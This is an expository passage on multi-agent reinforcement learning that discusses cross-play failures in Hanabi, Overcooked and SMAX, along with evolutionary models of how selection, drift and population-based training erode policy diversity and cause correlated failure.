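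Hu and colleagues, whose lever game was the model for the meeting-point game, trained twelve Hanabi policies with each of four methods, using several network designs. Policies trained with SAD, the basic self-play method, scored 23.97 with their own partners and 2.52 with partners from other runs, a loss of 89% by the joint-policy correlation formula. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

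Their remedy, *Other-Play*, uses the symmetries of the game, which are the ways of relabelling it that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi these are the reorderings of the five colours, of which there are $5! = 120$, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) notes. Other-Play replaces the self-play objective with

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

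where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after a random relabelling. In practice, each agent sees its own random renaming of the colours in every episode. Suppose a pair starts to use "red" to mean "play your newest card". The partner now sees that hint as red in only one episode in five, so the convention rarely pays and training doesn't strengthen it. A hint that just tells the partner which cards share a colour works under any renaming.

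| Training method | With own partner | With partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether a card is playable or can be discarded, which encourages agents to act on what the hints literally reveal. All four methods look equally good in self-play. Other-Play doesn't remove every private convention. One agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are renamed because the choice of colour doesn't matter.

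Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The test was small, but it shows that cross-play scores can be a poor guide to how well an agent plays with people. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, more than twice its score with people.

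### Cross-play in 2025 and 2026

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which developers often don't have. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead learns transformations that leave the expected return roughly unchanged, including some that go beyond relabelling. Hanabi policies trained with eleven such transformations scored about 23.6 on average when their partner was altered by one of them, chosen at random.

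Forkel and colleagues found a simpler approach that doesn't need symmetries. Many algorithms use *entropy regularisation*, which adds a bonus to the training objective for keeping a policy's choices random. In the three-action game, the first action earns $(2-2+1)/3 = 1/3$ on average against a completely random partner, while the third earns 1. If the bonus keeps both agents random enough, chance early choices can't grow into a convention, and both agents come to favour the third action. After training, the researchers remove the randomness by having the policy always take its most probable action.

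They proved that in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy in any cooperative game of this kind, and that this policy treats equivalent actions alike. In Hanabi, a standard algorithm with a raised bonus achieved near-perfect cross-play between runs, better than all the earlier specialised methods. In Overcooked, cross-play could keep improving as the bonus rose to at least five times the size used in earlier studies. Hanabi is therefore no longer a good example of a game where separate runs cannot cooperate. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) likewise reports that an agent trained in self-play scores as well with partners from other runs as it does in self-play.

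Training runs can all arrive at the same policy and still play badly. Forkel and colleagues acknowledge that in Yokai, a newer cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make all runs agree produced extremely poor play.

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing the random seed is enough to imitate a partner from another developer. The study used 22 versions of Other-Play, written for Yokai, that differed in details such as network type and learning schedule. It discarded the 11 versions that played badly even in self-play. Policies from the rest averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. Seeds were thus a fair substitute for separately written code in this one game, provided that everyone used the same method and got it to work, but human partners meet neither condition.

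### Altered opponents in SMAX

Teams can fit their opponents as closely as partners fit each other. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using SMAX, a simulator of small battles modelled on the strategy game StarCraft II. Teams trained with two standard algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, against the default computer-controlled opponent won nearly every battle against it. Their win rates collapsed when the researchers changed the opponent's strategy, even though each agent still had the partners it had trained with.

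Teams trained against several opponents can still do badly against new ones. Kim and colleagues defined 63 opponent strategies and three starting distances between the teams, giving 189 configurations. Teams trained on several configurations won about 60% of battles in those and about 20% in new ones. Adding a component that infers the kind of opponent from the battle so far narrowed the gap only slightly.

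The paper's method, LEICA, separates the parts of the battle that the team's actions immediately change, such as its own positions, from the parts that mainly depend on the opponent. It learns to predict how changes on the team's side affect the opponent's next response. Agents receive extra reward for changes that influence the opponent or matter for winning. The table shows win rates averaged over five battle scenarios.

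| Configurations in training | MAPPO, seen | MAPPO, new | LEICA, seen | LEICA, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.7% | 66.5% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| 10 | 53.7% | 19.7% | 76.1% | 55.1% |
| 30 | 53.5% | 17.2% | 63.5% | 33.9% |

Across all three sizes, LEICA raised the win rate in new configurations from 34.5% to 59.5%. Most of the gain seems to come from the extra reward. In a version where the researchers divided the battle into its two parts by hand, removing that reward cut the win rate in new configurations from 56.5% to 28.1%.

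The table does not show that more varied training makes teams less robust. The new configurations differ from row to row, and every team trained for the same 10 million steps, so those with 30 configurations had less practice in each. The opponents also followed fixed strategies, so Kim and colleagues leave open how LEICA would do against opponents that learn.

### Incompatible conventions and unfamiliar situations

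A policy may score poorly with a new partner because their conventions clash, which neither can fix through skill without information about the other. It may also score poorly because the partner's habits create situations it never practised, and broader training can help with that.

The cat-and-dog game that Hayler and colleagues used with language models isolates the problem of clashing conventions. Alice sees an animal and can switch on a lamp to tell Bob which it is. A correct guess by Bob earns the pair 10, and a wrong one loses them 10. However much Bob practises, he can't learn what a lit lamp means to someone he has never met. If a stranger is equally likely to use either meaning, relying on the lamp earns 0 on average. Alice can instead remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which loses the pair 5 but guarantees a total of 5.

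*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) changed this game so that the conventions no longer clash. Alice presses one of several buttons, and a numbered bulb lights up. An even number always means one animal and an odd number the other, so Bob can guess correctly with any partner. Yet policies from ten self-play runs failed with partners they hadn't trained with, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob that trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

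The same team then asked which problem explains the losses in Overcooked. They had policies from ten runs play with one another, saved every tenth state, and used these states as starting points for further training. Each policy still trained only with its own partner, so policies from different runs could not develop a shared convention. The team repeated the procedure ten times during training and kept total training the same as in ordinary self-play.

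| Kitchen | Ordinary training: own partner | Ordinary training: strangers | Wider starting states: own partner | Wider starting states: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the cross-play loss in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar states. The figures support this best in Forced Coordination, where the loss with strangers fell from 31% to 4%. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it fell from 55% and 64% to about 25%. The remaining loss could come from real clashes, such as which way to walk round the ring, or from states that the procedure still missed. The experiment used only artificial partners, so it doesn't show how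 much of the loss with people has the same cause.

In SMAX, teammates trained together and have no convention to share with their opponent, so unfamiliar situations are the more likely cause of failure. Even so, training on 30 configurations left a large gap, which suggests that wider experience helps only where what was learned still applies. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion after more than 82,000 experiments on tasks such as traffic control and robot hands. Policies that coped with disturbed actions across the whole team could still fail when one agent's observations were disturbed.

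When a policy's conventions clash with its partner's, it needs information about the partner, which it can sometimes gather during play. Ni and colleagues describe a signalling game of 16 rounds in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob earns 1 for guessing the number, loses 1 for a wrong guess, or passes for 0, and then learns the right answer. Suppose Alice gives each number its own letter, with all $4! = 24$ such codes equally likely and the numbers drawn at random. A Bob who sticks to the code from his own training guesses right a quarter of the time and scores −8 on average. If he passes on the first three new letters and remembers the answers, he can work out the fourth by elimination and scores about 13, compared with 16 for a Bob who trained with this Alice.

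In practice, a single policy trained with many partners often fails to learn this kind of adaptation. Ni and colleagues found that such a policy tended to settle on one fixed compromise as the number of training partners grew. They got better results with several specialised policies and a component that infers which one suits the current partner. In Overcooked, this method matched or beat the single policy in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the agents could see only part of the kitchen.

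When agents can't learn about each other during play, their developers can agree on a general rule beforehand. Hayler and colleagues gave language models a short instruction to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. Pairs of different models scored well below 5 in the cat-and-dog game without the instruction, but consistently removed the wall when they had it. Greater capability was not a reliable substitute for the instruction, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. The instruction also had a drawback, because agents that received it kept choosing the safe option in games where they could have built up a convention as they played.

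## How selection and learning remove variety from a population

Several of the remedies above need a varied set of policies, either as training partners or as specialists to choose from. Such a set tends to lose its variety once training or selection favours some members over others. The mathematics of this loss comes from evolutionary biology, and much of it also applies to learning algorithms.

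### The replicator equation

Imagine a population in which several strategies spread by copying. Let $x_i$ be the share of the population that follows strategy $i$, and let $f_i$ be its *fitness*, the rate at which its copies multiply. The average fitness is $\bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j$. The *replicator equation* gives the change in each share over time $t$:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

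A strategy spreads if its fitness is above the average and shrinks if it is below. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) derives the equation from exponential growth. If each strategy multiplies at its own rate $f_i$, the whole population grows at the average rate $\bar f$, and a strategy's share grows at the rate $f_i - \bar f$. Because the equation multiplies this rate by the share $x_i$, a share of zero stays at zero, and selection alone can't bring back a strategy that has died out.

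In machine learning, fitness is usually the training score or a ranking based on it. A strategy's performance under other conditions therefore does not affect whether it survives.

When each $f_i$ is fixed, the average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness:

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt} = \sum_i f_i\,\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_i x_i f_i (f_i - \bar f) = \sum_i x_i (f_i - \bar f)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

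The third step works because deviations from an average cancel out, so subtracting $\bar f \sum_i x_i (f_i - \bar f)$ changes nothing. The result is a simple version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the biologist Ronald Fisher named in 1930. Selection needs differences in fitness to raise the average, and it removes those differences as it proceeds. Krug (2018) points out in *Population Genetics and Evolution* that selection ends when the fittest type has taken over and the variance has reached zero.

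Suppose two strategies with fitness 1.05 and 1.00 start with equal shares of a population. In each generation, selection multiplies each strategy's share by its fitness, and the shares are then rescaled to sum to 1. After $t$ generations, the stronger strategy outnumbers the weaker by $1.05^t$ to 1.

| Generation | Share of the weaker strategy | Average fitness | Variance in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
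| 0 | 50% | 1.0250 | 0.000625 |
| 25 | 22.8% | 1.0386 | 0.000440 |
| 50 | 8.0% | 1.0460 | 0.000184 |
| 100 | 0.75% | 1.0496 | 0.000019 |

In a population of 100, a share of 0.75% is less than one individual, so the weaker strategy has probably disappeared by then. (The continuous equation gives 0.67%, because growth compounds slightly faster.) The population has lost nearly all its variety, while its average fitness has risen by only 2.4%. If the next change of conditions favours the weaker strategy, there may be no copy left to select.

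Selection alone can only spread strategies that are already in the population. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the same result for separate generations and notes that, without mutation, average fitness rises only until just the fittest of the original types remain. Strategies of exactly equal fitness can coexist under the equation, however differently they behave, because selection acts only on differences in fitness.

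The variance identity fails when a strategy's fitness depends on what the others do. Baez shows that the change in average fitness then has an extra term, which can be negative. The prisoner's dilemma is an extreme case. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. If $c$ is the share of cooperators, their fitness is $3c$ and that of defectors is $1+4c$, so defectors always spread. As they take over, the population loses its variety and its average fitness, $1+3c-c^2$, falls from nearly 3 to 1. In other games the shares of the strategies cycle, and *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) shows that average fitness can rise and fall along the cycle.

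### How fast the best individual takes over

*Evolutionary algorithms* are search methods that keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the better ones, and vary the copies. A common way to choose which to copy is *tournament selection*, in which the algorithm picks a few candidates at random, copies the best into the next generation, and repeats until the new generation is full.

Goldberg and Deb (1991) calculated how quickly selection removes variety in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*. They measured it by *takeover time*, which Rudolph defines as the expected number of rounds of selection until a population that starts with one copy of its best individual consists entirely of copies of that individual.

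With tournaments of two, the winner is something other than the best type only if both contestants are. If $Q_t$ is the share of the population that is not of the best type in generation $t$, then on average

$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q_t = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^{2^t}$$

in a population of $n$ individuals. Goldberg and Deb count the takeover as complete when $Q_t$ reaches $1/n$, which takes about

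$$t^* \approx \log_2 n + \log_2(\ln n)$$

generations. For $n = 100$ this is 8.8. The best type starts with 1% of the population, has about 15% after four generations and 47% after six, and passes 99% in the ninth. A larger population provides little protection, since 10,000 individuals take only about 16.5 generations. Larger tournaments speed up the process. With eight contestants, a population of 100 takes about three generations.

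The size of the best individual's advantage doesn't appear in the formula. If the algorithm measures fitness without error, an individual that is better by one part in a million wins its tournaments just as reliably as one that is twice as good. When copying is instead proportional to fitness, as in the earlier example, an individual with a 5% advantage takes about 188 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population, and one with a 0.1% advantage takes about 9,200. An algorithm that selects by rank can therefore discard most of its alternatives over a trivial difference in score.

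Goldberg and Deb found that the best type spreads even faster in the Genitor algorithm, which replaces the worst individual each time it adds a new one. In one version, the best type grows about 7.4-fold over a generation's worth of copying, compared with at most twofold in tournaments of two. They suspected that Genitor's designer had turned to large or multiple populations because of the resulting loss of variety.

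These figures are for selection acting alone on a fixed set of individuals. A working algorithm also creates new individuals, so the takeover time is better treated as an estimate of how long the original variety lasts.

### Loss by chance

Variety disappears even when no strategy is better than any other. In the *Wright–Fisher model*, each of the $N$ members of a new generation copies a random member of the old one. Let $D_t$ be the probability that two different members of generation $t$ follow different strategies. Two members of the next generation have the same parent with probability $1/N$, in which case they are alike. Otherwise they have different parents, which follow different strategies with probability $D_t$. On average, then,

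$$D_{t+1} = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)D_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_t = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^t D_0$$

For $N = 100$, diversity halves about every 69 generations. Biologists call this process *drift*. It is very slow in large populations, and *Population genetics* (2024) gives an example in which diversity takes 1.38 million generations to halve. Sets of neural-network policies take a lot of compute to train and are usually much smaller. With 20 members that copy one another at random, diversity halves in 13 or 14 generations.

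Krug explains that without differences in fitness, the descendants of one original member eventually fill the whole population. This takes on the order of $N$ generations, and every original member has the same chance of being that ancestor.

Drift can also override selection. Krug gives the probability that a type with a relative advantage $s$ takes over from $n$ initial copies, in a model that replaces one individual at a time:

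$$\frac{1-(1+s)^{-n}}{1-(1+s)^{-N}}$$

For the two strategies with fitness 1.05 and 1.00, starting with 50 copies each in a population of 100, this gives the stronger one about a 92% chance of taking over and the weaker one 8%. If the stronger strategy starts as a single copy, its chance is only about 4.8%. Most improvements therefore vanish by chance while they are still rare. Selection reliably outweighs drift only when $s$ is much larger than $1/N$, so in a population of 100 an advantage well below 1% hardly affects the outcome.

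### Premature convergence

A population has *converged* when it has become nearly uniform. *Premature convergence* occurs when a population converges before the search has found a good solution, leaving its members too similar for recombination to produce anything better.

Goldberg and Deb describe how selection for good features can remove other good features. In a population of driving policies, for example, the best early policy might brake very well but steer badly. Selection copies the whole policy, so bad steering spreads along with good braking, and the policies that steered well disappear. Braking has a large effect on the score, so the population settles on one braking method early. By the time smaller differences in steering would begin to affect selection, good steering may be gone from the population.

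Mutation then has to restore the missing parts of a solution. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of regaining any given part. If three missing parts help only in combination, a copy must regain all three at once, which happens in about one copy in a million. Goldberg and Deb note that the waiting time is reasonable for small combinations but grows exponentially with their size.

Weaker selection reduces this risk but slows improvement. *Tournament versus Fitness Uniform Selection* (Legg, Hutter and Kumar) describes this trade-off as the basic difficulty in setting the strength of selection. If selection is too strong, the population gets stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

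### The same equation inside a single learner

A reinforcement learner doesn't need a population of agents to lose variety in this way. Many policies choose actions through a *softmax*, which turns a score $y_a$ for each action into a probability:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{y_a}}{\sum_b e^{y_b}}$$

*Policy gradient* methods adjust the scores in the direction that increases the expected return. The *natural* gradient is a variant that measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change, instead of how much the scores change. For a single decision it gives

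$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{dt} = \pi(a)\,\big[q(a) - v\big]$$

where $q(a)$ is the expected return of action $a$ and $v$ is the policy's average return. This is the replicator equation, with probabilities of actions in place of shares of a population. An action whose return is slightly below average becomes steadily rarer until the agent practically stops trying it. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) adds that when a learner estimates returns from a limited sample of rewards, the probabilities also fluctuate at random, much as shares do under drift.

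The match is exact only in simple cases. A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so an update for one situation also changes the policy in others. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) adapts the equation to networks by applying the natural gradient only to the softmax at the output.

Their paper also shows that the ordinary softmax gradient makes a lost action harder to recover. It changes each score by

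$$\frac{dy_a}{dt} = \pi(a)\,\big[q(a) - v\big]$$

whereas the natural gradient leaves out the factor $\pi(a)$. Suppose an action with a probability of 1% becomes better than average. Under the ordinary gradient its score rises at one fiftieth of the rate for an equally good action with a probability of 50%.

Hennes and colleagues tested this in a coin-matching game. The learner wins 1 if it shows the same side as its opponent and loses 1 otherwise. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The researchers compared each learner's total with that of a player who always shows tails. An algorithm equivalent to the replicator equation fell short by a roughly constant amount, however long the game was. The ordinary gradient's shortfall grew with the length of the game, and in direct proportion to it once the learner had a third action that always lost. The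 learner knew the payoff of every action in every round, so a lack of information didn't cause the slow recovery.

The ordinary gradient also reduces variety among equally good options. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a mixture of fixed policies in which training changes only the softmax weights. They proved that the weights of all but the best policies go to zero and that, if several policies tie for best, any initial lead among them keeps growing. The replicator equation would leave the ratio between tied policies unchanged.

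Suppose policies A and B are equally good and start with weights of 40% and 30%, while an inferior policy, C, has the other 30%. By the time C has fallen to 1%, the ordinary gradient has moved A to about 71% and B to 28%. Under the replicator equation, they would be at about 57% and 42%. The results differ because the extra factor $\pi(a)$ in the ordinary gradient gives the more common policy larger updates.

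Barzdukas and colleagues then produced this kind of selection in a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They first trained it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then made it answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The setup is deliberately artificial, but it shows that training can remove a useful behaviour without penalising it on the tasks where it was useful.

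### Population-based training

*Population-based training* combines learning with selection. Several policies train in parallel, each with its own learning rate and other settings. At intervals, the algorithm compares their scores, replaces the network weights and settings of the worst performers with copies from better ones, and slightly changes the copied settings. This directs computing time towards promising policies, but each replacement also deletes what the losing policy had learned.

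The number of independent policies can shrink quickly. For example, in a population of 20, the worst four policies might each copy a different one of the best four after every round of training. If the ranking of the original policies and their descendants stays the same, all 20 descend from a single policy after six rounds. In practice the loss can be slower, because rankings change as the policies learn and the copies diverge with further training. But in a game that depends on conventions, a copy starts with its parent's convention, and training does not push it away from that convention if its partners follow the same one. A population of 20 may then offer hardly more variety than one self-play run.

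### What slows or stops the loss

*Mutation* continually reintroduces strategies that selection removes. In the two-strategy example, suppose that 0.1% of the stronger strategy's copies turn into the weaker one in each generation. The weaker strategy then settles at about 2.1% of the population, because mutation replaces it as fast as selection removes it. In a population of 100, that is two individuals on average. Large populations can hold more variety if useful mutations arrive faster than any one of them can take over. Krug estimates that in a long-running experiment with *E. coli* bacteria, a successful mutation needed roughly 2,000 times as long to take over as the next one needed to appear, so many improved types competed at once.

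An *entropy bonus* works in a similar way on the actions of a single policy. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) uses a form that in effect adds $-\tau \log \pi(a)$ to an action's reward, a term that grows as the action becomes rarer. For a single decision with fixed returns $q(a)$, the action probabilities settle in proportion to $e^{q(a)/\tau}$. If two actions return 1.05 and 1.00, the weaker one keeps a probability of about 27% with $\tau = 0.05$, but only 0.67% with $\tau = 0.01$. The bonus therefore has little effect unless $\tau$ is comparable to the difference in returns.

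Making each policy more random doesn't necessarily make policies differ more from each other. Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with a large entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, to make separate runs arrive at compatible policies. This helped cooperation because it removed differences between the runs.

An algorithm can also set a minimum probability for each policy in a collection. Lanctot and colleagues did this when they used the replicator equation to decide how often a learner should face each policy. With ten policies and an exploration setting of 0.1, the minimum is 1% each. The rule keeps weak policies in use as opponents, but it can't add strategies that the collection never contained.

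*Separate subpopulations* limit how far a successful individual can spread. Each group evolves on its own, with occasional exchanges of individuals. This protects against chance losses, because different groups lose different strategies. It protects less against selection for a shared objective, since a strategy that scores best in every group will eventually take over each of them. Some algorithms instead let a new individual replace only an existing one that resembles it. *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2022) tested such a rule on a problem with two equally high peaks. With a small population and few candidates for replacement compared each time, one version soon lost all the individuals on one peak's side.

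Variety lasts best when a strategy's payoff falls as it becomes more common. Suppose agents can forage at two sites with fitness $1.05 - 0.1x$ and $1.00 - 0.1(1-x)$, where $x$ is the share of agents at the first site. Fitness is equal at the two sites when $x = 0.75$. If a larger share goes to the first site, the second becomes the better choice, so selection keeps a quarter of the population there. Legg and colleagues examine an artificial version, a selection scheme that favours fitness levels with few individuals instead of high fitness.

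Selection for coordination, by contrast, removes alternatives at an increasing rate. As in the meeting-point game, a convention gives each agent a higher reward the more agents follow it. This happens even when all the conventions would be equally good if everyone followed them.

### Independent training runs

These mechanisms do not operate between self-play runs that never exchange weights or play one another. Such runs may still vary little, either because several reached the same convention by chance or because all of them had the same bias.

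In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a rendezvous task in which two agents must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. They ran five experiments, each with four self-play policies trained from different random seeds. Counting only each policy's most frequent landmark, they found that the experiments covered 4, 3, 3, 3 and 1 of the four landmarks, an average of 2.8.

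Teiletche and colleagues call this mode collapse, but chance alone would produce about the same result. If four policies each choose a landmark at random, any given landmark is missed with probability $(3/4)^4$, so the expected number covered is

$$4\left[1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^4\right] \approx 2.73$$

In one experiment, all four policies chose the western landmark. If policies chose at random, all four would agree with a probability of 1 in 64, but the chance of this happening at least once in five experiments is about 8%. Across all five experiments, the 20 policies split 3, 4, 6 and 7 among the four landmarks, which is also compatible with random choice.

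The lack of variety within each policy is clearer. Of the 20 policies, 13 each kept to one landmark for meetings in all 20 test episodes, and the other seven each used two. A partner trained with only one of these policies would get little or no practice at most of the landmarks.

If the choices are random, more runs are a simple remedy. Eight would cover about 3.6 landmarks on average, and sixteen about 3.96. Extra runs help less when all the runs tend to favour the same choices. As in the meeting-point game, the chance that two runs agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of each outcome. Krug uses the same formula for the chance that two populations of bacteria acquire the same mutation first. For 48 mutations that increase resistance to an antibiotic, a shared first mutation became more likely as the dose rose.

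Teiletche and colleagues' results in Overcooked look more like a shared bias toward the same actions. On average, fetching onions and putting them in the pot made up about 80% of the self-play pairs' recorded actions, while serving soup rounded to 0% for all 20 policies. Since these agents also received rewards for intermediate steps, they may have learned to collect the easier rewards without completing the task. Further runs with the same rewards would probably produce more policies that fill pots and few that serve soup.

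## What a uniform population loses when conditions change

Losing variety does not hurt a population's performance until conditions change. The population then adapts more slowly than a varied one would, and its members are more likely to fail at the same time.

### Waiting for a lost strategy

In the two-strategy example, 100 generations of selection reduced the weaker strategy to 0.75% of the population. Suppose a rule change then swaps the two fitness values, so that the rare strategy has 1.05 and the common one 1.00. The common strategy outnumbers the rare one by $1.05^{100}$ to 1, or about 131.5 to 1, and each generation divides this ratio by 1.05. The rare strategy needs another 100 generations to reach half the population, and about 94 more to reach 99%. If the change had come at generation 50, when the rare strategy still had 8% of the population, it would have needed only 50 generations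 to reach half.

But in a population of 100, the rare strategy has probably died out. If one copy in 10,000 mutates into it each generation, a mutant appears about once every 100 generations. Each mutant has only a 4.8% chance of taking over, so it takes about 21 mutants on average, or about 2,100 generations, for one to succeed.

A large population can replace a lost strategy much faster. With 10,000 members, a mutant appears every generation and the expected wait is 21 generations. But this applies to strategies one mutation away. If the lost strategy needs three changes at once, which happen together in one copy in a million, the expected wait is about 2,100 generations even with 10,000 members.

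### Evolutionary rescue

The population in this example stays the same size however badly its members do. A living population that no longer replaces itself shrinks, so it has to adapt before it dies out. Biologists call adapting in time *evolutionary rescue*, a term Gomulkiewicz and Holt coined in *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* (1995). They compared the time a declining population takes to become dangerously small with the time selection takes to adapt it to the new conditions.

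Barfield and Holt (2016), in *Evolutionary rescue in novel environments*, restate one of the original models. Each individual has a trait, such as the temperature it prefers, and its fitness falls as the trait moves away from the best value. A sudden change moves the best value to a distance $d_0$ from the population's average. From then on,

$$N_{t+1} = \bar W_t\, N_t, \qquad \bar W_t = \hat W\, e^{-d_t^2/2(w+P)}, \qquad d_{t+1} = \frac{w + (1-h^2)P}{w+P}\; d_t$$

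Here $N_t$ is the population's size, $\bar W_t$ is the average number of surviving offspring, and $\hat W$ is the value $\bar W_t$ would have if the average trait were exactly right. $P$ is the variance of the trait, and a larger $w$ means that fitness falls off more slowly. The *heritability* $h^2$ is the share of the variance that offspring inherit, and if it is zero, the distance never shrinks.

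A population of 1,000 individuals with $\hat W = 1.3$, $w = 4$, $P = 1$ and $d_0 = 3$ starts with an average of only 0.53 surviving offspring each. With a heritability of 0.5, the distance shrinks by 10% per generation, and the population falls to about 160 in six generations before it grows again. With a heritability of 0.2, the population has the same amount of variation but passes less of it on, so the distance shrinks by only 4% per generation and the population falls for 16 generations, to about 15. If chance events usually wipe out populations below 50, only the first population is likely to survive.

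A population can also lose variety as it shrinks. When Barfield and Holt let heritability fall as the population shrank, a population of 1,000 recovered, while one of 700 with otherwise identical settings died out.

They also ran simulations with explicit genes and random events. They let 100 populations evolve separately under the same settings, then exposed 100 copies of each to the same sudden change. 44% of the copies survived, but the rate ranged from 3% to 98% depending on the starting population. The genetic variance at the moment of the change accounted for 53% of the differences in survival rates, and the average genetic value for 20%. According to *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue*, laboratory experiments have confirmed that rescue depends on a population's size, its genetic diversity and how poorly it fits the new conditions.

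Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, calculated how much a surviving minority is worth. Suppose the common type declines by a fraction $r$ per generation, while a rare type has an advantage $s$ that is larger than $r$. Each copy of the rare type then escapes chance loss with a probability of about $2(s-r)$. If $n$ copies exist when the change comes, or if the population of $N_0$ has to rely on new mutations that occur at rate $u$, the chances of rescue are

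$$P_{\text{existing}} \approx 1 - e^{-2n(s-r)}, \qquad P_{\text{new}} \approx 1 - e^{-2(N_0u/r)(s-r)}$$

The term $N_0u/r$ is the total number of mutants that the population produces before it disappears. It is finite because the population produces fewer mutants as it shrinks.

With 10,000 members, a mutation rate of one in a million, $s = 3\%$ and $r = 1\%$, that total is one, and the chance of rescue is about 4%. If 75 copies of the rare type (0.75% of the population) already exist when the change comes, the chance is 95%. Here, one existing copy helps as much as all the mutants the population can still expect. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) shows that, in general, existing copies matter more than new mutations when their share of the population exceeds $u/r$.

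A higher mutation rate usually makes rescue more likely, but Uecker, Osmond and colleagues note in *Modeling evolutionary rescue* that this stops being true at very high rates if many mutations are harmful. High rates also favour strategies that tolerate mutation. Suppose one type has fitness 1.10 but mutation ruins 20% of its copies, while another has fitness 1.00 and loses only 5%. Their effective growth rates are 0.88 and 0.95, so the second type outcompetes the first. If mutation were ten times rarer, the rates would be about 1.08 and 0.995, and the first type would outcompete the second.

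A policy that tolerates mutation is not necessarily robust to a changed environment. A driving policy may work just as well after small random changes to its network's weights and still let the car slide off an icy road.

The race against extinction doesn't apply directly to software, because a set of policies on a server doesn't shrink when its members score badly. It does apply when failures use up a limited resource, such as the money an operator will spend before switching the system off. Developers can also save old policies and bring them back, which a living population cannot do.

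### Shared failure

Adding agents can make a system more resilient only if some agents still work when others fail. *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) describes the intuitive view that systems with more agents are more resilient because the working agents can compensate for those that fail.

Suppose the scores of $n$ agents each have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is $1/n^2$ times the sum of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each:

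$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \rho\,\frac{n-1}{n}\right)$$

Averaging over ten independent agents reduces the variance to a tenth of a single agent's variance, $\sigma^2$. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ between agents, it falls only to $0.55\sigma^2$, and a thousand agents would barely improve on that, because the variance can't fall below $\rho\sigma^2$. If all the agents respond identically, averaging doesn't reduce the variance at all.

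The chance of total failure depends even more on whether the agents fail independently. If each of ten agents fails with probability 0.1, all ten fail together with probability 0.1 when they are identical and $10^{-10}$ when they are independent.

A weak correlation can hide most of this danger, so a developer who measured only pairwise correlations could easily miss it. Suppose that, with probability 1%, a change occurs that defeats all ten agents, and that otherwise each fails independently about 9.1% of the time. Each agent still fails with probability 0.1, and the correlation between two agents' failures is only about 0.09. But all ten fail together about 1% of the time, which is a hundred million times as often as if their failures were independent. The variance of their average is less than twice what it would be under independence.

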